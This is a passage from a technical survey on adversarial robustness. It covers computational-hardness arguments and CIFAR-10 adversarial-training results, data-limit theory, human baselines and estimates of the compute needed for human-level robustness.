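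Suppose training takes a trillion steps. An attacker can start at an early stage and repeatedly give the model its own answer as the next input. Each valid answer advances the stage by at least √ℓ, so about two million rounds would take the attacker past stage one trillion. The model cannot contain correct stages far beyond the work done in training, so it must eventually fail. The attacker then encrypts the input on which it failed, and the defender cannot tell the encrypted input from a natural one.

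An active defender continues the computation from the stage it receives, which takes only about a million more steps. It can answer any input that an attacker can produce with a budget comparable to the training budget. It also defeats every proposed transferable attack within that budget, so the task has no transferable attack either.

This separation cannot occur in classification, because an ordinary defence can run the active defender's computation within its flagging rule and flag any disagreement with the published model. It is still unknown whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence below the quadratic gap, or whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a larger gap.

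The active defender in this construction does not use the trained model to answer, so it poorly represents a system that reasons for longer. The experimental evidence that Gluch and colleagues cite is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found that using more computation when answering made reasoning models more robust to many attacks, with some exceptions. Croce and colleagues tested classifier defences that adapt to each input and found that none improved on fixed defences once the attacks took the adaptation into account.

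### Ordinary image classifiers

The tasks that computational hardness protects are designed to include signatures or other cryptography, which photographs do not contain. Efficient attacks already find adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers, so hardness does not protect those classifiers.

A camera could digitally sign its photographs, but this would only detect changes made after the picture was taken. If someone put a misleading sticker on a road sign, the photograph would be accurate and its signature would be valid. A car also has to act on its camera's images, so refusing to classify them may not be an option.

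Garg and colleagues argue that natural tasks might still benefit from limiting the adversary's computing power, because a large input can be altered in exponentially many ways and searching through them could be hard. They suggest proving robustness against efficient attackers only, since existing certificates also cover attackers with unlimited computing power and may therefore be too pessimistic. But the number of possible changes does not by itself make the search hard. With a halfspace, for example, an adversary can calculate the worst of exponentially many changes directly from the weights.

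The failure of one attack also does not show that adversarial examples are hard to find, since another attack may succeed, as Awasthi and colleagues found with their digit classifier. Computational protection for an image classifier would need a proof that finding its adversarial examples is as hard as some problem believed to be intractable. In 2020, Garg and colleagues listed such protection for natural tasks, including image classification, as an open problem.

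## CIFAR-10: what robust training has achieved

No theorem settles whether photographs are hard to classify robustly, but researchers have spent years training networks to do it. The most studied benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the standard task, the adversary may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

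A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever the adversary does within this limit. The correct answer is always the original image's label, so robust accuracy is one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk. A classifier that labels every image a cat has a robust accuracy of 10 per cent.

The hardness theorems describe how computing time grows with the length of the input, so results on CIFAR-10, where that length is fixed, cannot confirm or refute them. The results can still make some of the four explanations proposed in 2018 (no robust classifier, too little data, too much computation, no good algorithm yet) more plausible than others.

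### Adversarial training

Nearly all the leading results come from *adversarial training*, which Madry and colleagues formulated as a problem with two opposed goals:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss L is large when the network f_θ gives the true label y a low probability. The adversary picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss small on average.

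In practice, projected gradient descent is used to search for δ. It starts from a random point within the limits and calculates how the loss responds to each colour value. It then moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. After ten steps, the training algorithm updates the weights on the altered image, with the original label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for each update at nine times that of an ordinary one.

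Ten steps are enough to cross the permitted range, which is 16/255 wide, but they may still miss the worst change, so a network's score depends on the attack used to measure it.

To make scores comparable, researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of the results. They admit only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because, they explain, other defences often just make the gradient harder to follow. They also invite attacks designed for a particular network, and some of these have lowered its score. *MeanSparse* (2024), for example, adds a filter that blocks small variations in a network's internal features. The filtered network scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.10 under an attack that works around the filter. Another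 entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20.

Every score of this kind is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one network with a mathematical proof of its robustness. The proof covers 32.24 per cent of test images, and the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73 per cent.

### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

When Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed the four explanations, the best defence had a robust accuracy below 50 per cent, while ordinary networks classified over 95 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The leaderboard gives these figures for some of the main results since then:

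| Year | Network | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | More photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
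| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two numbers in each network's name give its depth in layers and its width. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights. The last row is the record of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network processed 500 million images in training, which took over 10^21 arithmetic operations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first. Progress has slowed, from a gain of nearly 22 points between 2018 and 2020 to about 8 over the next four years.

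Much smaller networks do much worse. A ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reaches 50.45 per cent robust accuracy in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). Larger changes to the images are also much harder to resist. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a similar small network's robust accuracy falls from 46.95 per cent at 8/255 to 22.29 at 16/255 and 11.48 at 32/255. The last figure is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

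Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best standard one, which classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly. On average, the robust networks score 12 percentage points lower than that network and 7.6 points lower than standard networks of the same or a similar design. The record network is almost 6 points below the best standard one.

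Adversarial training helps on average over many kinds of image corruption, but adversarially trained networks can do worse than standard ones on some. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, a standard network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent.

These gains are evidence against one kind of computational barrier. If CIFAR-10 resembled the tasks with pseudorandom functions, every efficient learner would stay close to the accuracy of guessing, and larger networks would not help. At 8/255, efficient training does far better than guessing. A barrier could still exist at a higher accuracy or a larger radius.

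### Too little data

The main argument that robustness needs more data comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified the whole training set correctly even under attack. On test images, its ordinary accuracy was about 87 per cent, but its robust accuracy was only 47 per cent.

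The 1988 reductions show that it is hard to find a rule that fits the sample, but fitting the sample was the easy part of robust training on CIFAR-10. Computational hardness could still be an obstacle, because the cryptographic theorems are about the difficulty of predicting new labels.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that a shortage of examples alone can cause a gap of this kind. In their model, a label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ is unknown and has length √d. From one example (x, y), a learner can set w = yx and classify each new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), this rule is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs.

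Suppose d = 10,000, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. For a new input of class 1, w·x′ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is almost always right. But the coordinates of w are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.07. An adversary who can change each coordinate of x′ by 1/4 can lower the sum by about 10,200, enough to make the rule fail on about half of all inputs. If the learner averages yx over four examples instead of using one, much of the noise in w cancels. The sum still averages 10,000, but its standard deviation falls to about 1,350 and the adversary can lower it by only about 5,400. The robust error is then below 0.1 per cent.

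When the adversary can change each of the d coordinates by a small constant ε, a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 1/2. This holds even with unlimited computing time, so a shortage of examples, rather than computational limits, could explain why robust learning is hard.

The gap is large because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples in this model. Learning linear separators without assumptions about the distribution already takes a number of examples proportional to d, far more than √d, so the gap is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem that robustness adds only a constant factor in the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their sample bound gives a robust classifier for essentially this task from O(d) examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires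 More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice to learn a robust classifier.

The gap also depends on the distribution. A second model of Schmidt and colleagues resembles Nakkiran's example, with coordinates of 1 or −1 that are each weakly correlated with the label. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why networks achieve high robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. That accuracy was already around 90 per cent in 2018.

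Training on more images has greatly improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For WideResNet-70-16, it rose from 57.14 per cent to 65.87 per cent with additional photographs, and later to 70.69 per cent with synthetic images, though training methods also improved in between.

The synthetic images come from generators that learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, and the leaderboard does not count them as extra data. The generator and the classifier together form one algorithm that starts from the original photographs. If this algorithm reaches about 70 per cent, the photographs must have contained enough information for that result, and the earlier networks failed to extract it. At the levels reached so far, this favours the explanation that better algorithms were missing. It also shows that the effect of a better algorithm can be mistaken for the effect of more data. It is unknown whether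 the original 50,000 images contain enough information for human-level robustness.

### Whether a robust classifier exists

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises theorems about the concentration of measure, which support the view that no classifier can be robust. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube, and a classifier divides that space into a few regions of reasonable size, most points lie close to a point in another region.

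Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. This weakens the argument of Fawzi and colleagues about images generated from Gaussian noise. A typical vector of 3,072 noise values has length 55, so a change of length 1 is less than 2 per cent of its length. With 20 values the typical length is about 4.5, so the same change is over a fifth of it and may well be visible in the image.

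Human vision is the usual evidence that robust classifiers exist, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested it on adversarial images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 test images, either without any attack or under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. They were right on about 64 per cent of the attacked images, 25 percentage points fewer than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy under attack is 90.46 per cent.

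Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images to be *invalid*, meaning that people could no longer reliably see an object of the original class. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The adversary had changed the correct answer, as with parity functions. So for roughly 7 per cent of the test set, the robustness that the benchmark measures may be impossible or undesirable. Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.49 per cent and the people score 96.46 per cent.

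The human figure is an estimate based on three people, all of whom co-wrote the paper. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and attacks optimised against people might fool them more often. Still, people recognise many images that the best network misclassifies, which suggests that a more robust classifier exists and that a brain can run it quickly.

Such a classifier may still be hard to learn. In some of the tasks built from cryptography, robust classification is easy with a key, but no efficient learner can find that key. Evolution and years of seeing could likewise have given people something that a learner cannot extract from 50,000 labelled thumbnails in any feasible time. Human performance is therefore evidence against the first explanation but does not help distinguish between the other three.

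### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are fooled because they rely on patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. In an experiment described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, they slightly altered training images so that a standard network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the class the network had assigned it. For example, an altered image of a bird that the network classified as a bicycle was labelled "bicycle". A new network trained only on these images did well on unaltered test images.

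Nearly every label in that training set looks wrong to a person. The new network can only have learned the right classes from the small alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in natural images of those classes. This helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

The added coordinate in the Gaussian task of Bubeck and colleagues is a fragile clue of this kind, but it is not what makes the task hard to learn robustly. The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows that photographs also contain fragile clues, but not how hard the sturdier ones are to learn. Adversarially trained classifiers have learned enough of the sturdier clues to classify nearly three quarters of the test images correctly under attack.

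Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric description of what goes wrong. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a standard network with a robust accuracy of 0 assigned them to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. They then measured how many dimensions these images fill, using a formula that gives k when the variation is spread equally over k directions. The images fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

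A region that fills almost every dimension comes close to almost every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a small number to the full 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust networks' regions were far from the dimension of photographs. This correlation does not explain why training produces high-dimensional regions or how much computation it would take to avoid them.

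### How much computing human-level robustness would take

The cost of further progress is the most direct evidence about computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic data, they model the loss under attack as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last one never does, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent, close to the estimate for people. They calculate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network needed. That is some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors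 of the time.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a similar pattern of diminishing returns on other tests. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the failure rate by about 13 points, averaged over random noise, masks and unusual images, which are not worst-case changes.

The 10^30 figure is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, for one family of networks and one way of training them. It is not a lower bound for other algorithms, and the same paper shows how to reduce the computation needed. Using as much computation as the previous record holder, a network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images, scored 71.59 per cent, compared with the earlier record of 70.69.

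Even if the estimate is right, it does not show hardness in the sense of the theorems. In the formula, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power law in the network's size and the amount of data. The resources needed to bring it below a given level are therefore polynomial in the inverse of that level, which learning theory counts as efficient. Exponential growth with the number of pixels would be a different finding, which experiments on images of one size cannot reveal.

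*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers about the same question. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the odd inputs on which networks fail. Robust accuracy has since risen with network size and data, as Christiano's view implies, but the computing power estimated to be necessary to reach the human level is too great for anyone to test whether the rise continues that far. A training method that reached it with less computing power would settle the question for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Continued failure would not show that Yudkowsky was right, because a suitable algorithm could exist that nobody has found.
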